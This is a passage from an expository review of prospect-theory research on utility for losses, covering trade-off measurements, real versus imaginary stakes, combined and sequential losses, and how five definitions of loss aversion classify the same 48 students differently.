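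Comparing two gambles is also harder than comparing a gamble with a sure amount. Wakker and Deneffe dropped nine of the 54 people in their experiment on years of life. One could not answer the questions, five gave answers that implied preferring less to more, and three left questions blank. Wakker and Deneffe expected the task to become easier with practice because the gauge outcomes never change.

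People can also avoid the difficulty by adding the same amount every time, as 16 of 81 did in Wakker and Deneffe's two experiments. Their answers are indistinguishable from those of people with linear utility, so some people whose utility appeared linear in the studies of losses may have been doing the same. This would pull the median exponent towards 1 and hide curvature in either direction. The traditional method has a similar weakness, since 20 of the same 81 people answered its questions by calculating the average outcome.

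Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that people asked to fill in an amount may pay too much attention to amounts. They point out that a distortion, like the decision weight, cancels if it is the same in every question. But Fennema and van Assen found a new violation of procedure invariance in the trade-off method. Procedure invariance means that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same preferences, so the violation suggests that some distortions do not cancel.

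The losses in these sequences are generally imaginary. They need to be large because utility is nearly linear over a short range, and nobody would volunteer for an experiment with real losses of thousands of euros. In Etchart-Vincent's pilot sessions, however, the losses reached the price of a flat, and the students, aged about 21, seemed not to grasp what losing so much would mean. She reduced the amounts until the last loss in the sequence averaged about the price of a medium-sized car.

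The best reply on this point comes from another experiment by Etchart-Vincent and L'Haridon, described in the 2008 paper by Abdellaoui and colleagues. They compared imaginary losses with real losses, both when participants first received money to cover them and when they did not, and found no systematic differences. This is reassuring for modest stakes, but it doesn't show what people would do with a real loss of €10,000, since no one can run that comparison. According to the 2007 paper, real payment tends to reduce risk seeking, so imaginary losses may make people look somewhat more risk seeking than they are.

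### A taste for money or a perception of numbers

A standard sequence shows which losses a person treats as equally far apart, but it does not explain the spacing. The usual economic explanation of curved utility, that an extra euro matters less to someone who already has many, works for gains but cannot account for convex utility for losses. It predicts that each further euro lost will hurt more than the one before, because the person has become poorer.

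One possible explanation for diminishing sensitivity is the way people perceive numbers. Wakker, Köbberling and Schwieren (2007), in *Prospect-Theory's Diminishing Sensitivity Versus Economics' Intrinsic Utility of Money*, separate the intrinsic value of money from what they call the numerosity effect, the tendency to go by numbers and ignore the units. The difference between 100 and 200 seems larger than the difference between 1,100 and 1,200, regardless of what the money can buy.

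Perception and the intrinsic value of money both make utility concave for gains, but for losses perception makes it convex while the intrinsic value of money still makes it concave. Etchart-Vincent uses this conflict to explain why studies find different shapes of utility for losses, and why most of those that find convexity find less curvature than for gains. The median exponents from 2008 fit her explanation well, at 0.86 for gains and 1.06 for losses. Those from 2007 do not, because they were almost equal, at about 0.72.

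Noisy-coding models offer a mechanism for the perceptual part. Suppose a person registers each amount with a random error proportional to its size, and then adjusts this impression towards the amounts that are typical in the situation. Very large amounts then tend to seem smaller than they are. If both the errors and the typical amounts follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the person's average estimate of an amount x is proportional to x^β, with

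β = σ²/(σ² + ν²),

where σ² is the variance of the typical amounts and ν² that of the errors. An exponent of 0.92 requires an error variance only about 9% as large as the variance of the amounts. The person in this model has no taste for or against larger losses, but would still give widening steps in a trade-off sequence.

The same formula also implies that if people adjust to the range of amounts in an experiment, a wider range should raise σ² and bring the exponent closer to 1. But the two studies that used unusually wide ranges of losses found lower exponents. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the model, because the studies also differed in their samples and questions.

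The introduction of the euro allowed a more direct test. One euro replaced about 40 Belgian francs, so a much smaller number now represented the same purchasing power. Wakker and colleagues measured Belgians' attitudes to risk before and after the change. If intrinsic value determines those attitudes, people should make the same choices whether equivalent sums are in francs or euros, but their choices may change if the numbers themselves matter.

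The prediction is tentative because the test cannot detect every numerosity effect. If someone has a power utility function, dividing all amounts by 40 multiplies every utility by the same constant, so their choices don't change. The currency change can therefore reveal an effect of numbers only if curvature differs between large and small numbers.

The distinction matters to anyone who uses the measurements to give advice. Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method mainly for analysts who help clients make decisions and want utilities that represent what their clients really value. If utility for losses bends because people misjudge large numbers, an analyst who bases a recommendation on the measured curve would repeat the client's mistake.

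## Large and repeated losses

The trade-off studies found slightly convex utility for losses on average, but nearly all their losses were hypothetical and people considered each one separately. Marginal disutility might stop falling once a loss is real and large enough to matter, or when one loss follows another.

### Real losses of up to €90

Experimenters cannot take money from volunteers, so in an experiment with real losses they must first give people the money they might lose. People may not much mind losing money they have only just received. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2006), in *Averting risk in the face of large losses*, tried to solve this by waiting four months between handing out the money and running the session with possible losses. Students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona took a quiz and received €30, €45, €60 or €90 in cash, depending on their rank. They promised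 to return for a session in which they might lose money, and 55 of the 60 returned.

Each student then made up to seven choices, with possible losses from €3 to €90 but never more than the student had earned. One group of 21 chose between a 20% chance of losing the full amount and a sure loss of 20% of it. For the other 34, both percentages were 80%. At €60, for example, they could lose €48 for sure or take an 80% chance of losing €60. A random draw decided which choice counted. Everyone who lost money paid, though some who owed a lot took a few days.

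| Possible loss | €3 | €6 | €12 | €30 | €45 | €60 | €90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled, 20% chance of loss | 86% | 71% | 62% | 29% | 23% | 27% | 33% |
| Students choosing | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Gambled, 80% chance of loss | 91% | 97% | 71% | 47% | 50% | 35% | 37% |
| Students choosing | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 26 | 17 | 8 |

The sure loss always equals the gamble's average loss, so choosing the gamble is risk seeking. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre conclude that "when it matters, most people display risk aversion".

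The evidence that most people take the sure loss is weak when there is an 80% chance of a large loss, the case that matters most for prospect theory. Only students who did well in the quiz could face the largest amounts. Eleven of 17 took the sure loss at €60 and five of eight did at €90, and neither result is reliably different from an even split. The evidence that the size of the stake affects choices is much stronger. Of the 17 students who chose at both €3 and €60, 11 gambled at €3 and took the sure loss at €60. The other six gambled both times, so nobody switched the other way.

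The delay seems to have made most students feel that the money was their own. In the first group, 59% said losing would be very painful because the money was theirs, while about a fifth expected no pain because it wasn't theirs. People tend to take more risks with money they regard as a windfall, so any students who still felt that way were probably less cautious at high stakes as a result.

These choices say less about curvature than about risk attitude. A student prefers the sure loss of 0.8x if

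D(0.8x) < w−(0.8) · D(x).

If sensitivity to losses diminishes, D(0.8x) is more than 0.8 · D(x), so the sure loss can be better only if the decision weight is above 0.8. Prospect theory usually assumes that people underweight high probabilities. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre prove that convex utility and underweighting together imply that a person will gamble here. A student who took the sure loss therefore violated at least one of the two assumptions, but we can't tell which one from the choice, for the same reason that risk seeking does not prove convexity.

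With the 1992 median weight of about 0.67, utility would have to be strongly concave, because the last fifth of the loss would have to account for more than a third of the disutility. With a weight of 0.85, convex utility with an exponent of 0.75 would also fit. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre did not try to estimate the weight or the curvature of utility.

The switching is a more serious problem for the usual formulas. If a person has power utility and fixed weights, multiplying all the amounts by the same number should not affect their choices, just as changing from francs to euros should not. Eleven switches in one direction and none in the other are hard to attribute to error. Either utility is not a power function, or the weights change with the stake.

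The same trend appeared in matching experiments with gains. With a 20% chance of winning, the share who gambled fell from 92% at €3 to 17% at €90, and with an 80% chance it fell from 57% to 5%. The students thus became more cautious with both gains and losses as the stakes rose. Prospect theory has utility curving in opposite directions for gains and losses, so if curvature mattered more at larger stakes, it would make people more cautious with gains but bolder with losses.

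### Markowitz's hypothesis and the fear of ruin

The economist Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that attitudes to risk change with the stakes. Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017) recount his thought experiment in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*. Most people might pay $1 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $10, but very few would, or could, pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of losing $10 million.

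Markowitz weighted outcomes by their untransformed probabilities, so he had to explain both choices by the shape of utility. He proposed that utility is concave for small losses and convex for large ones. As losses grow, marginal disutility therefore rises at first and then falls, whereas in prospect theory it falls from the start. He also proposed that utility is convex for small gains and concave for large ones.

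Fear of ruin suggests a third shape, in which marginal disutility falls at first but rises as a loss begins to threaten something the person cannot do without. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that aversion to losses might increase sharply near the loss that would force someone to sell their house, and that such effects could make utility concave over part of the range. There is some evidence for this shape. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre cite a 1980 study by Dan Laughhunn, John Payne and Roy Crum in which most business managers switched to risk aversion when the possible loss was ruinous. The seven students in Etchart-Vincent's 2009 experiment whose utility was convex for moderate losses and concave for larger ones also fit.

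A cut-off such as bankruptcy or unpaid rent can make people cautious or lead them to gamble, depending on whether the sure loss reaches it. Suppose that each euro lost hurts equally, but a loss of €500 or more also leaves the rent unpaid, which hurts as much as losing another €300. Suppose also that decision weights equal probabilities. A sure loss of €400 then has a disutility of 400, and an 80% chance of losing €500 has a disutility of 0.8 × 800 = 640, so the person takes the sure loss. If the amounts are €600 and €750 instead, the sure loss has a disutility of 900 and the gamble has a disutility of 0.8 × 1,050 = 840. The person now gambles, because only the gamble offers a chance of paying the rent.

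A cut-off at ruin might explain Markowitz's example. Someone who cannot pay $1 million would be ruined by the sure loss but has a 90% chance of avoiding ruin by gambling. Refusing to pay then shows very little about how fast marginal disutility falls for losses too small to ruin them. A cut-off explains the Barcelona students' choices less convincingly, since most of them could presumably lose €60 and still pay their rent.

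### Imaginary stakes of up to £100,000

Since power utility cannot accommodate any change in attitude with the stakes, Bouchouicha and Vieider tested a logarithmic function. For a loss of size x, it is

U(−x) = −(λ/δ) · log(1 + δx),

and for gains it is (1/γ) · log(1 + γx). A positive δ means convex utility for losses. The function is almost straight over small amounts, and its curvature has more effect on choices as the stakes rise.

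Combined with decision weights, this logarithmic utility function can reproduce Markowitz's choices without his concave section. The 1992 median parameters give a 10% chance of a loss a weight of about 0.17. With that weight, a person prefers a sure loss of a tenth of the amount when the stakes are small, because overweighting the 10% chance has more effect than diminishing sensitivity, and gambles once the possible loss exceeds about 2.2/δ. So even if people chose as Markowitz expected, their marginal disutility could be falling at every size of loss.

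Bouchouicha and Vieider's first experiment offered 45 students at the University of Reading gambles with no losses and prizes from £10 to £200, at probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. They drew two people from the class and paid each for one choice. At even odds, students were risk seeking for the smallest prize and risk averse for the largest, and logarithmic utility fitted better than a power or exponential function.

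Their second experiment used imaginary gains and losses from £200 to £100,000 and paid students a fixed £15. They excluded 10 of the 51 students for inconsistent answers, leaving 41. Students again became more cautious as the gains grew, but showed no clear trend as the losses grew, at any probability. They were risk averse at a 10% chance of loss, roughly neutral at 50% and risk seeking at 90%, whatever the stake. These results support neither Markowitz's pattern for losses nor a fear of ruin that grows with the stakes.

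The fitted utility for losses was almost linear. With £100,000 as the unit of money, δ was 0.06, which means that losing a second £50,000 hurts only about 3% less than losing the first. The 95% confidence interval for δ narrowly included zero, which would make utility exactly linear. For gains, the corresponding drop was about 33%. The logarithmic function's advantage in this experiment therefore came mainly from gains, as Bouchouicha and Vieider acknowledge, and the paper is not good evidence that utility for losses is logarithmic.

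A positive δ would also make choices less cautious as losses grew, whereas the Barcelona students became more cautious. A negative δ could produce their switch from gambling to the sure loss. Marginal disutility would then rise with the size of the loss, and total disutility would grow without limit as the loss approached −1/δ, which is one way to represent ruin.

Real payment may explain why the two studies disagree. Bouchouicha and Vieider suggest that students find it hard to imagine losing sums they are unlikely to have. In a 1990 experiment by Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, with losses from $0.10 to $10, risk aversion increased with the amount when the money was real but not when it was imaginary. But Etchart-Vincent and L'Haridon found no systematic difference between real and imaginary losses. The two studies also covered different amounts, with real losses of up to €90 in Barcelona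 and imaginary losses of at least £200 in Reading. Most of the change in Barcelona came between €3 and €30, so attitudes might shift over small sums and then level off.

Larger stakes could instead change the decision weights. Helga Fehr-Duda and colleagues reported in 2010 that higher stakes affected the fitted weights more than the fitted utility, which conflicts with prospect theory's assumption that weights depend only on probabilities. In their first experiment, Bouchouicha and Vieider found the same when they used power utility, but the effect disappeared with logarithmic utility, so the choice of function explained part of the problem. In their second experiment, some of the effect remained when they compared the two lowest stakes with the rest, but only for gains.

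For losses, the evidence that probability weights change comes from Etchart-Vincent's 2004 study, in which people underweighted high probabilities less when the imaginary losses were larger. Weaker underweighting would make people somewhat more cautious, but it cannot explain why a student with linear or convex utility would choose a sure €48 loss over an 80% chance of losing €60. The student would have to overweight the high probability, giving it a weight above 0.8.

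### Two losses together or apart

Diminishing sensitivity also matters for losses that are certain. As in Kahneman and Tversky's split-loss problem, D(a + b) is less than D(a) + D(b), so one combined loss should hurt less than the same two losses experienced separately. With an exponent of 0.88, a single loss of $150 has about 7% less disutility than separate losses of $100 and $50. The economist Richard Thaler inferred in 1985 that people would prefer to combine their losses.

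Thaler's survey supported this. He asked who would be more upset, someone who made two mistakes costing $100 and $50 or someone who made one costing $150. Of 87 students, 76% chose the person with two mistakes and 16% the person with one. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated the question with 505 Americans online. The shares were 42% and 14%, with 44% seeing no difference. More people still chose the person with two mistakes than the person with one, but they were no longer a majority. However, two mistakes may upset people more than one regardless of the money.

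Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, kept the number of losses fixed and varied their timing. They reasoned that events on the same day are easier to combine than events two weeks apart, so people should prefer to have both losses on the same day. Most people in their survey thought it was better to have the losses two weeks apart, and so did most of Li and Feldman's 495 respondents.

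| Losses | Survey | Same day is worse | Two weeks apart is worse | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 and $50 | 1990 | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| $100 and $50 | 2025 | 61% | 19% | 19% |
| $20 parking ticket and $25 bill | 1990 | 75% | 17% | 7% |
| $20 parking ticket and $25 bill | 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |

In the text of their article, Li and Feldman say these answers show that combined losses are less upsetting, but the counts show that most people would rather spread losses out.

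Thaler and Johnson also asked people whether losing $9 would hurt more on its own or after losing $30, which comes close to asking about marginal disutility. In their two samples, 55% and 75% said it would hurt more after the earlier loss, and only 13% and 22% said it would hurt less. When the earlier loss was $1,000, however, 33% said losing the $9 would hurt more and 50% said it would hurt less. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that a modest loss makes people more sensitive to the next one, while a huge loss makes $9 seem trivial.

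Li and Feldman replicated only the first half of this pattern. In their survey, 86% said that losing $9 would hurt more after a loss of $30, and 79% said so after a loss of $1,000. But they had simplified the wording, and some respondents may have compared how bad they would feel overall. Someone who has lost $1,009 is worse off than someone who has lost $9, regardless of how much the last $9 hurt. The original questions carry some of the same risk, so I would not treat either set of answers as a measurement of the curve.

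A shifted reference point does not explain the preference for spreading losses out. Suppose people get used to the first loss within two weeks and measure the second from their new position. Each loss then starts at zero, where the curve is steepest, and the total is D(a) + D(b). If both losses come on the same day and people have no time to adjust, the total is only D(a + b), so same-day losses should hurt less. If people adjust immediately, the timing should make no difference.

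Ellen Evers and Alex Imas offered another explanation in a 2019 working paper, published in 2022 with a third author, Kang. According to *Evers and Imas 2019 on Mental Accounting* (2020), a blog summary, they propose that people group events by the salient features they share. Closeness in time is one such feature, so other things being equal, people should want their losses close together. But a parking ticket and a bill may seem too different to combine even on the same day. This can explain why closeness in time fails to help, but by itself it predicts that people will be indifferent to the timing, and most were not.

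People will actually prefer to spread losses out only if the first loss makes the second harder to bear for a while. The reason could be emotional or financial. A person with $120 in the bank can pay $100 today and $50 after the next payday, but cannot pay $150 today. Both effects are possible even if utility for a single loss is not concave, so an exponent measured from single losses may be wrong for losses that arrive together.

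### Gambling after a loss

Choices after an earlier loss are more informative than ratings of how much the loss hurts, and here the reference point changes the prediction. In one question Thaler reported, people had just lost $30 and could accept or refuse an even chance of winning or losing $9. If they still measure outcomes from their position before the loss, they are choosing between a sure loss of $30 and an even chance of losing $21 or $39, and the 1992 median parameters predict that they will gamble. If they measure from their position after the loss, the gamble is an ordinary mixed bet, and loss aversion predicts that they will refuse it. Among the original business students, 60% refused, and Li and Feldman found that 83% did.

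In another question, people who had lost $30 could take $10 for sure or a one-in-three chance of winning $30. With the same parameters, prospect theory predicts that they will gamble if their reference point is their wealth before the loss, and take the $10 if it is their wealth after the loss. 60% of the business students gambled. Most therefore chose as if the reference point had not moved, although in the earlier question most chose as if it had, after the same loss. Thaler and Johnson suggest that people do not usually combine a new outcome with an earlier loss, but find a chance to break even especially attractive.

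The attraction of breaking even was weaker in the replication, where 24% gambled for the $30, compared with 17% who accepted the $9 bet. Li and Feldman point out that the $9 bet could add to people's losses, whereas the $30 gamble could not. The difference between the two questions may therefore be due more to the possibility of a further loss than to the chance of breaking even.

Field evidence is similar. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* follows the decisions of individual horse-race bettors and finds that they bet cautiously after losses but still preferred bets that could bring them back to even. The two tendencies are compatible because a bettor can try to break even without choosing a riskier bet.

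*Closing a Mental Account* suggests when the reference point moves. It builds on Imas (2016), which distinguishes a realized loss, which a person has paid, from a paper loss on an investment still open. After a realized loss, the person adopts a new reference point and becomes more cautious. After a paper loss, the person keeps the old reference point, so they are still on the convex part of the curve and may gamble to recover. An experimenter can test this by arranging in advance whether people pay a loss immediately or leave it open. Imas's test used a gamble with a small chance of a large win, so people might behave differently with more symmetric bets.

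## Five definitions of loss aversion applied to the same 48 people

Utility is curved, so the weight of a loss relative to a gain depends on which loss an analyst compares with which gain. By 2007, published loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 1.43 to 4.8, but they came from different people and relied on different definitions, so nobody could tell how much of the spread came from the definitions. In their 2007 experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues measured utility for gains and losses in 48 people without assuming a formula for the curve. They calculated five indices of loss aversion for each person from the same answers.

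### The definitions and how they are related

The definition that Abdellaoui and colleagues take from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper compares totals. A person is loss averse if every loss outweighs a gain of the same size:

−U(−x) > U(x) for all x > 0.

The index is the mean or median of −U(−x)/U(x) over the amounts in the experiment.

Wakker and Tversky (1993), in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, compared steps instead of totals. Raising a loss from y to x must take away at least as much utility as raising a gain from y to x adds. For a smooth curve with slope U′, this means

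U′(−x) ≥ U′(x) for all x > 0,

and the index is the mean or median of U′(−x)/U′(x). Schmidt and Zank (2005), in *What is Loss Aversion?*, show that under the 1979 theory this condition is equivalent, ties aside, to Kahneman and Tversky's premise that people dislike even bets more as the stake grows. The comparison of totals needs only the dislike itself.

Neilson (2002), in *Comparative Risk Sensitivity with Reference-Dependent Preferences*, used average slopes, which are the disutility per franc of a whole loss and the utility per franc of a whole gain. The condition is

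U(−x)/(−x) ≥ U(y)/y for all positive x and y.

The gain and loss being compared no longer have to be the same size. The index divides the smallest average slope among losses by the largest average slope among gains. If decision weights equal probabilities, Vaidanis and Kountouris interpret the condition as never preferring a fair bet to no bet, even a lopsided one, such as a 90% chance of winning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 90.

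The strictest definition comes from a model of saving by Bowman, Minehart and Rabin (1994), in *Loss Aversion in a Consumption/Savings Model*, which appeared in a journal in 1999. Utility must be at least as steep at every loss as at every gain:

U′(−x) ≥ U′(y) for all positive x and y.

The index is the smallest slope for losses divided by the largest slope for gains.

Finally, Köbberling and Wakker divide the slope of U just below zero by its slope just above zero, U′(0−)/U′(0+), to keep loss aversion separate from curvature.

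Bowman and colleagues' condition implies Wakker and Tversky's, which is the special case where x equals y. It also implies Neilson's, because an average slope must lie between the smallest and largest slopes it averages. Wakker and Tversky's condition and Neilson's each imply that losses outweigh equal gains in total, again ignoring ties. This last condition implies a slope ratio of at least 1 at zero if both slopes there are finite. None of these implications holds in reverse.

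Wakker and Tversky's condition and Neilson's do not imply each other. With the 1992 power function, utility is 2.25 times as steep for losses as for gains at every equal amount, so Wakker and Tversky's condition holds. Neilson's fails, because losing $100 lowers utility by about 1.30 units per dollar, less than the roughly 1.74 per dollar that gaining one cent adds. Suppose instead that each dollar gained adds 1 unit, each of the first $100 lost takes away 3, and each of the next $100 takes away 0.5. Over this range, losses lower utility by an average of at least 1.75 per dollar, so Neilson's condition holds. But beyond $100 utility is flatter for losses than for gains, so Wakker and Tversky's fails.

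Neilson claimed that his condition and Bowman and colleagues' coincide if utility is S-shaped, meaning convex for losses and concave for gains. Vaidanis and Kountouris call his proof incomplete and add a requirement that no slope for losses be smaller than the slope for gains at zero. For S-shaped utility, this requirement is already Bowman and colleagues' condition, since gains are steepest at zero. Neilson's claim is correct if losses can grow without limit, because the average slope between zero and a very large loss approaches the slope at that loss. Over the limited range of an experiment, the two conditions can differ, as they do in the example with $200.

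Schmidt and Zank proposed a further definition that includes decision weights, but Abdellaoui and colleagues did not calculate it.

### Measuring the whole curve in four steps

Since the original trade-off method cannot put losses and gains on a common scale, Abdellaoui and colleagues used a procedure in four steps.

They began by finding a probability with a decision weight of exactly one half. For losses, they used a short trade-off sequence that started at a loss of 1,000 francs, with gauge outcomes of −100 and −600. This produced three losses, L0, L1 and L2, equally spaced in utility. They then looked for the probability p at which losing L1 for sure was as bad as losing L2 with probability p and L0 otherwise. At that point

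U(L1) = w−(p)U(L2) + (1 − w−(p))U(L0).

U(L1) lies halfway between the other two utilities, so w−(p) must be 1/2. The same questions with gains gave a second probability, possibly different from p, whose weight is 1/2.

In the second step, each new point on the loss curve took only one indifference. The researchers set U(−100,000) at −1. A sure loss then has a utility of −0.5 if it is as bad as a gamble that loses 100,000 francs with the half-weight probability and nothing otherwise. They split the intervals again in the same way to get 11 losses in all, many close to zero.

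The third step linked losses to gains through three indifferences at even odds. In an invented example, suppose the second step has shown that losing 15,000 francs has a utility of −0.25, and the person then gives these answers:

- Losing 15,000 for sure is as bad as an even chance of losing 44,000, so w−(1/2) · U(−44,000) = −0.25.
- An even chance of winning 85,000 or losing 44,000 is as good as no bet, so w+(1/2) · U(85,000) = 0.25.
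- An even chance of winning 85,000 is as good as gaining 29,000 for sure, so U(29,000) = 0.25.

Gaining 29,000 therefore adds as much utility as losing 15,000 takes away. This result doesn't require measuring the two decision weights, which may differ. Wakker and Tversky had used a similar method to express their definition in terms of choices, matching the gain and loss parts of a mixed prospect to sure amounts. Both arguments assume gain-loss separability, meaning that a mixed prospect is worth the sum of its gain part and its loss part.

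The last step used the half-weight probability for gains to find utility midpoints between zero and the matched gain. This gave eight points on the gain curve.

The participants were 48 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, near Paris. Each received 100 francs, about €16, for an interview of about an hour. All the gains and losses were hypothetical because the largest loss, 100,000 francs, was more than a year of the students' income of about 8,000 francs a month.

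The students chose between two options on a computer, and the program narrowed the range after each choice, so they never had to name an amount. In one example from the paper, the program tries losses of 4,000, 2,500, 1,750, 2,100 and 2,300 francs before setting the loss L1 at 2,200. After each series, the students indicated whether the two options were now finely balanced, and the program started again if they said no.

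### More convexity than in earlier studies

Abdellaoui and colleagues classified a student's utility for losses as convex if the slope changed in the direction convexity implies at 7 or more of the 11 points. By this rule, 33 students had convex utility for losses, 4 had concave utility and 11 were mixed. For gains, 34 students had concave utility. The full S shape, concave for gains and convex for losses, appeared in 26 students. A power function fitted the median answers closely, with an exponent of 0.74 for losses and 0.75 for gains.

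The 33 students with convex utility are 69% of the sample, compared with only 24% to 47% in the trade-off studies. Abdellaoui and colleagues are unsure why. Their amounts were larger than in most of those studies, but Etchart-Vincent used losses of similar size in 2004 and found less convexity. They also suggest that their questions may have been easier to answer than the trade-off questions.

Another difference is that every midpoint on a student's loss curve depends on the same half-weight probability, so an error in that number bends the whole curve in one direction. In the individual results that Abdellaoui and colleagues published in an appendix, one student had a half-weight probability of 0.14 for losses and a fitted exponent of 0.50, which is strongly convex. If that student had taken probabilities at face value, the same answers would give an exponent of 2.04, which is strongly concave.

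Changes in decision weights at larger stakes probably do not explain the extra convexity. The researchers used losses of a few thousand francs to find the probability with a decision weight of one half, then used that probability for losses of up to 100,000 francs. If people underweight high probabilities less when losses are larger, as Etchart-Vincent's 2004 results suggest, the true weight would be above one half for the larger losses, and the method would make utility look less convex than it is.

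### Why the indices disagree

The five indices gave these results:

| Definition | Median index | Mean index | Loss averse | Gain seeking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky: totals at equal amounts | 1.69 | 2.04 | 39 | 8 | 1 |
| Neilson: smallest average loss slope over largest average gain slope | 0.74 | 1.07 | 15 | 2 | 31 |
| Wakker and Tversky: slopes at equal amounts | 1.48 | 1.71 | 30 | 6 | 12 |
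| Bowman and colleagues: smallest loss slope over largest gain slope | 0.43 | 0.74 | 13 | 1 | 34 |
| Köbberling and Wakker: slopes at zero | 2.54 | 8.27 | 35 | 12 | 1 |

Much of this spread would appear even if people answered without error. Across the six pairs of median amounts that Abdellaoui and colleagues could compare, a gain had to be about 1.93 times as large as a loss to match it in utility. With an exponent of 0.74 for both gains and losses, a loss has 1.93^0.74, or about 1.63, times the utility of an equal gain. For a person with exactly this curve, the index based on totals and the index based on slopes at equal amounts are both about 1.63.

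The two strict indices, calculated from the measured points, are both about 0.6 for the same person. They compare a loss of nearly 70,000 francs, where the curve has flattened, with a gain of less than 2,000, where it is still steep. They also depend on the largest loss included in the experiment. If the experiment had stopped at a loss of about 15,000 francs, Neilson's index for this person would have been about 1.2, and the person would count as loss averse.

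The actual medians were 0.74 for Neilson's index and 0.43 for Bowman and colleagues'. Response errors may have lowered the second median in particular. That index is calculated from near-extreme slopes between neighbouring points, and a small error in either answer can change a slope greatly. Abdellaoui and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by using the second-smallest slope for losses and the second-largest for gains.

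An experiment cannot measure slopes exactly at zero, so for Köbberling and Wakker's index the researchers used the loss and the gain with a utility of 0.015 in absolute value. Dividing 0.015 by each amount gives two average slopes, and their ratio is the gain divided by the loss. For the person with the smooth curve, this ratio is 1.93 instead of 1.63 because the gain is further from zero than the loss, and the curve is flatter there.

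A few very large values raise the mean of this index to 8.27. Three students had indices of 71, 56 and 55, and without them the mean would be about 4.8. Such values can arise when the loss in the denominator is tiny. The program offered amounts in multiples of 10 francs, so a gain of 560 matched to a loss of 10 gives an index of 56, but a loss one step larger, at 20, would give 28. The median of 2.54 is a better summary, although the middle half of the students still ranged from 0.98 to 6.04.

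The student with an index of 56 had a power exponent of only 0.33 for losses, so utility fell steeply for the first few francs and then became almost flat. This student's index was 2.53 under Kahneman and Tversky's definition, 0.43 under Neilson's, 1.54 under Wakker and Tversky's and 0.12 under Bowman and colleagues'. Depending on the definition, the same person could be classed as extremely loss averse, moderately loss averse or not loss averse at all.

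As amounts rose, the median ratio of total disutility to total utility fell from 1.97 to 1.69, and the mean fell from 2.64 to 2.04. Bleichrodt and J. L. Pinto had found a similar decline in 2002 with health outcomes. The ratio of slopes at equal amounts showed no such trend. The two findings are compatible if the utility function is especially steep for losses close to zero and the slope ratio is roughly constant after that. The first few francs would then raise the ratio of totals at every amount, but by less as the amount grows. This is only a possible reading, since the medians at different amounts may come from different students.

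The counts in the table also do not follow the logical order of the definitions. If every loss outweighs an equal gain, the slope ratio at zero cannot be below 1, yet 39 students were loss averse by Kahneman and Tversky's definition, which compares totals, and only 35 by the slopes at zero. This is possible because, to allow for response error, a student met Kahneman and Tversky's definition if at least six of eight ratios were above 1, so the ratios nearest zero could be below 1. Similarly, two students met Bowman and colleagues' condition but failed Neilson's, which would be impossible with exact curves.

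### A consistency check that failed

Abdellaoui and colleagues checked the link between gains and losses with four further questions. Each paired a gain with the loss that should have matched it in utility, and they looked for the chance of winning at which a student would be indifferent to the bet. If U(G) = −U(L), indifference requires

w+(p) = w−(1 − p).

The amounts no longer appear, so p should be the same in all four questions. If the two weighting functions are equal, p should also be 0.5.

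The median answers, from the smallest pair to the largest, were 0.52, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.64. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the answers were equal (p = 0.001). Only the answer for the largest pair differed significantly from the others.

Students therefore wanted better odds than their own curves implied, especially when the stakes were high. If decision weights equalled probabilities, an answer of 0.64 would mean that the loss weighed 1.78 times (0.64/0.36) as much as the gain that was supposed to match it. With the 1992 weighting functions, the ratio is about 1.4. This discrepancy is large compared with a median index of 1.69.

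The failure also casts doubt on the finding that loss aversion declines as the stake grows. In the main data, losses seemed to weigh less relative to gains at larger amounts, but the answers to these four questions suggest the opposite. One possible cause of the failure is that a mixed prospect is not worth the sum of its parts, in which case the third step would link the two curves incorrectly. Another is that people may answer differently when the program varies a probability instead of an amount. The test cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that a curve measured without assuming a formula for utility can still fail to predict the same person's other choices.

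### The cost of assuming reflection

A researcher could ask many fewer questions by assuming reflection, which means that utility has the same curvature for losses as for gains. This assumption seems to fit the group better than it fits individual students. The median exponents for gains and losses were almost equal, but the correlation between a student's two exponents was only 0.389, and two rank-based measures of correlation were not significantly different from zero.

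To test how assuming equal exponents for gains and losses would affect the results, Abdellaoui and colleagues replaced each student's loss exponent with their gain exponent and recalculated all five indices. They counted a student as misclassified if the original data showed loss aversion but the recalculated data did not.

| Definition | Misclassified students | Share of all 48 | Share of those originally loss averse |
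|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky | 16 | 33% | 41% |
| Wakker and Tversky | 17 | 35% | 57% |
| Köbberling and Wakker | 18 | 38% | 51% |
| Neilson | 9 | 19% | 60% |
| Bowman and colleagues | 8 | 17% | 62% |

Misclassification seems least common under the two strict definitions when all 48 students are counted, but only because so few were loss averse by those definitions to begin with. Among the students who could be misclassified, it was most common under these two definitions.

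One student's exponents were 1.35 for gains and 0.43 for losses. Under a power function with the student's loss exponent, losing about 6 francs has 1.5% of the disutility of losing 100,000 francs. With the gain exponent, the figure is about 4,500 francs. Replacing the loss exponent with the gain exponent will therefore enormously change any index that relies on small losses.

The errors largely cancelled across the group. The median difference between the original and recalculated indices was close to zero for every definition and was statistically significant only for Neilson's. Reflection may therefore be acceptable for estimating a typical value in a sample like this one, but it is a poor way to identify which people are loss averse or to relate loss aversion to individual characteristics such as age or income.

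### Strict definitions and usable ones

A theorist has good reason to prefer a strict definition. Bowman and colleagues wanted to show that people resist cutting their consumption after bad news about future income more than they resist raising it after good news, provided their income is uncertain enough. Proving this may require comparing a loss with a gain of a very different size. A strict definition covers every such pair, so the proof needs no further assumptions about the amounts.

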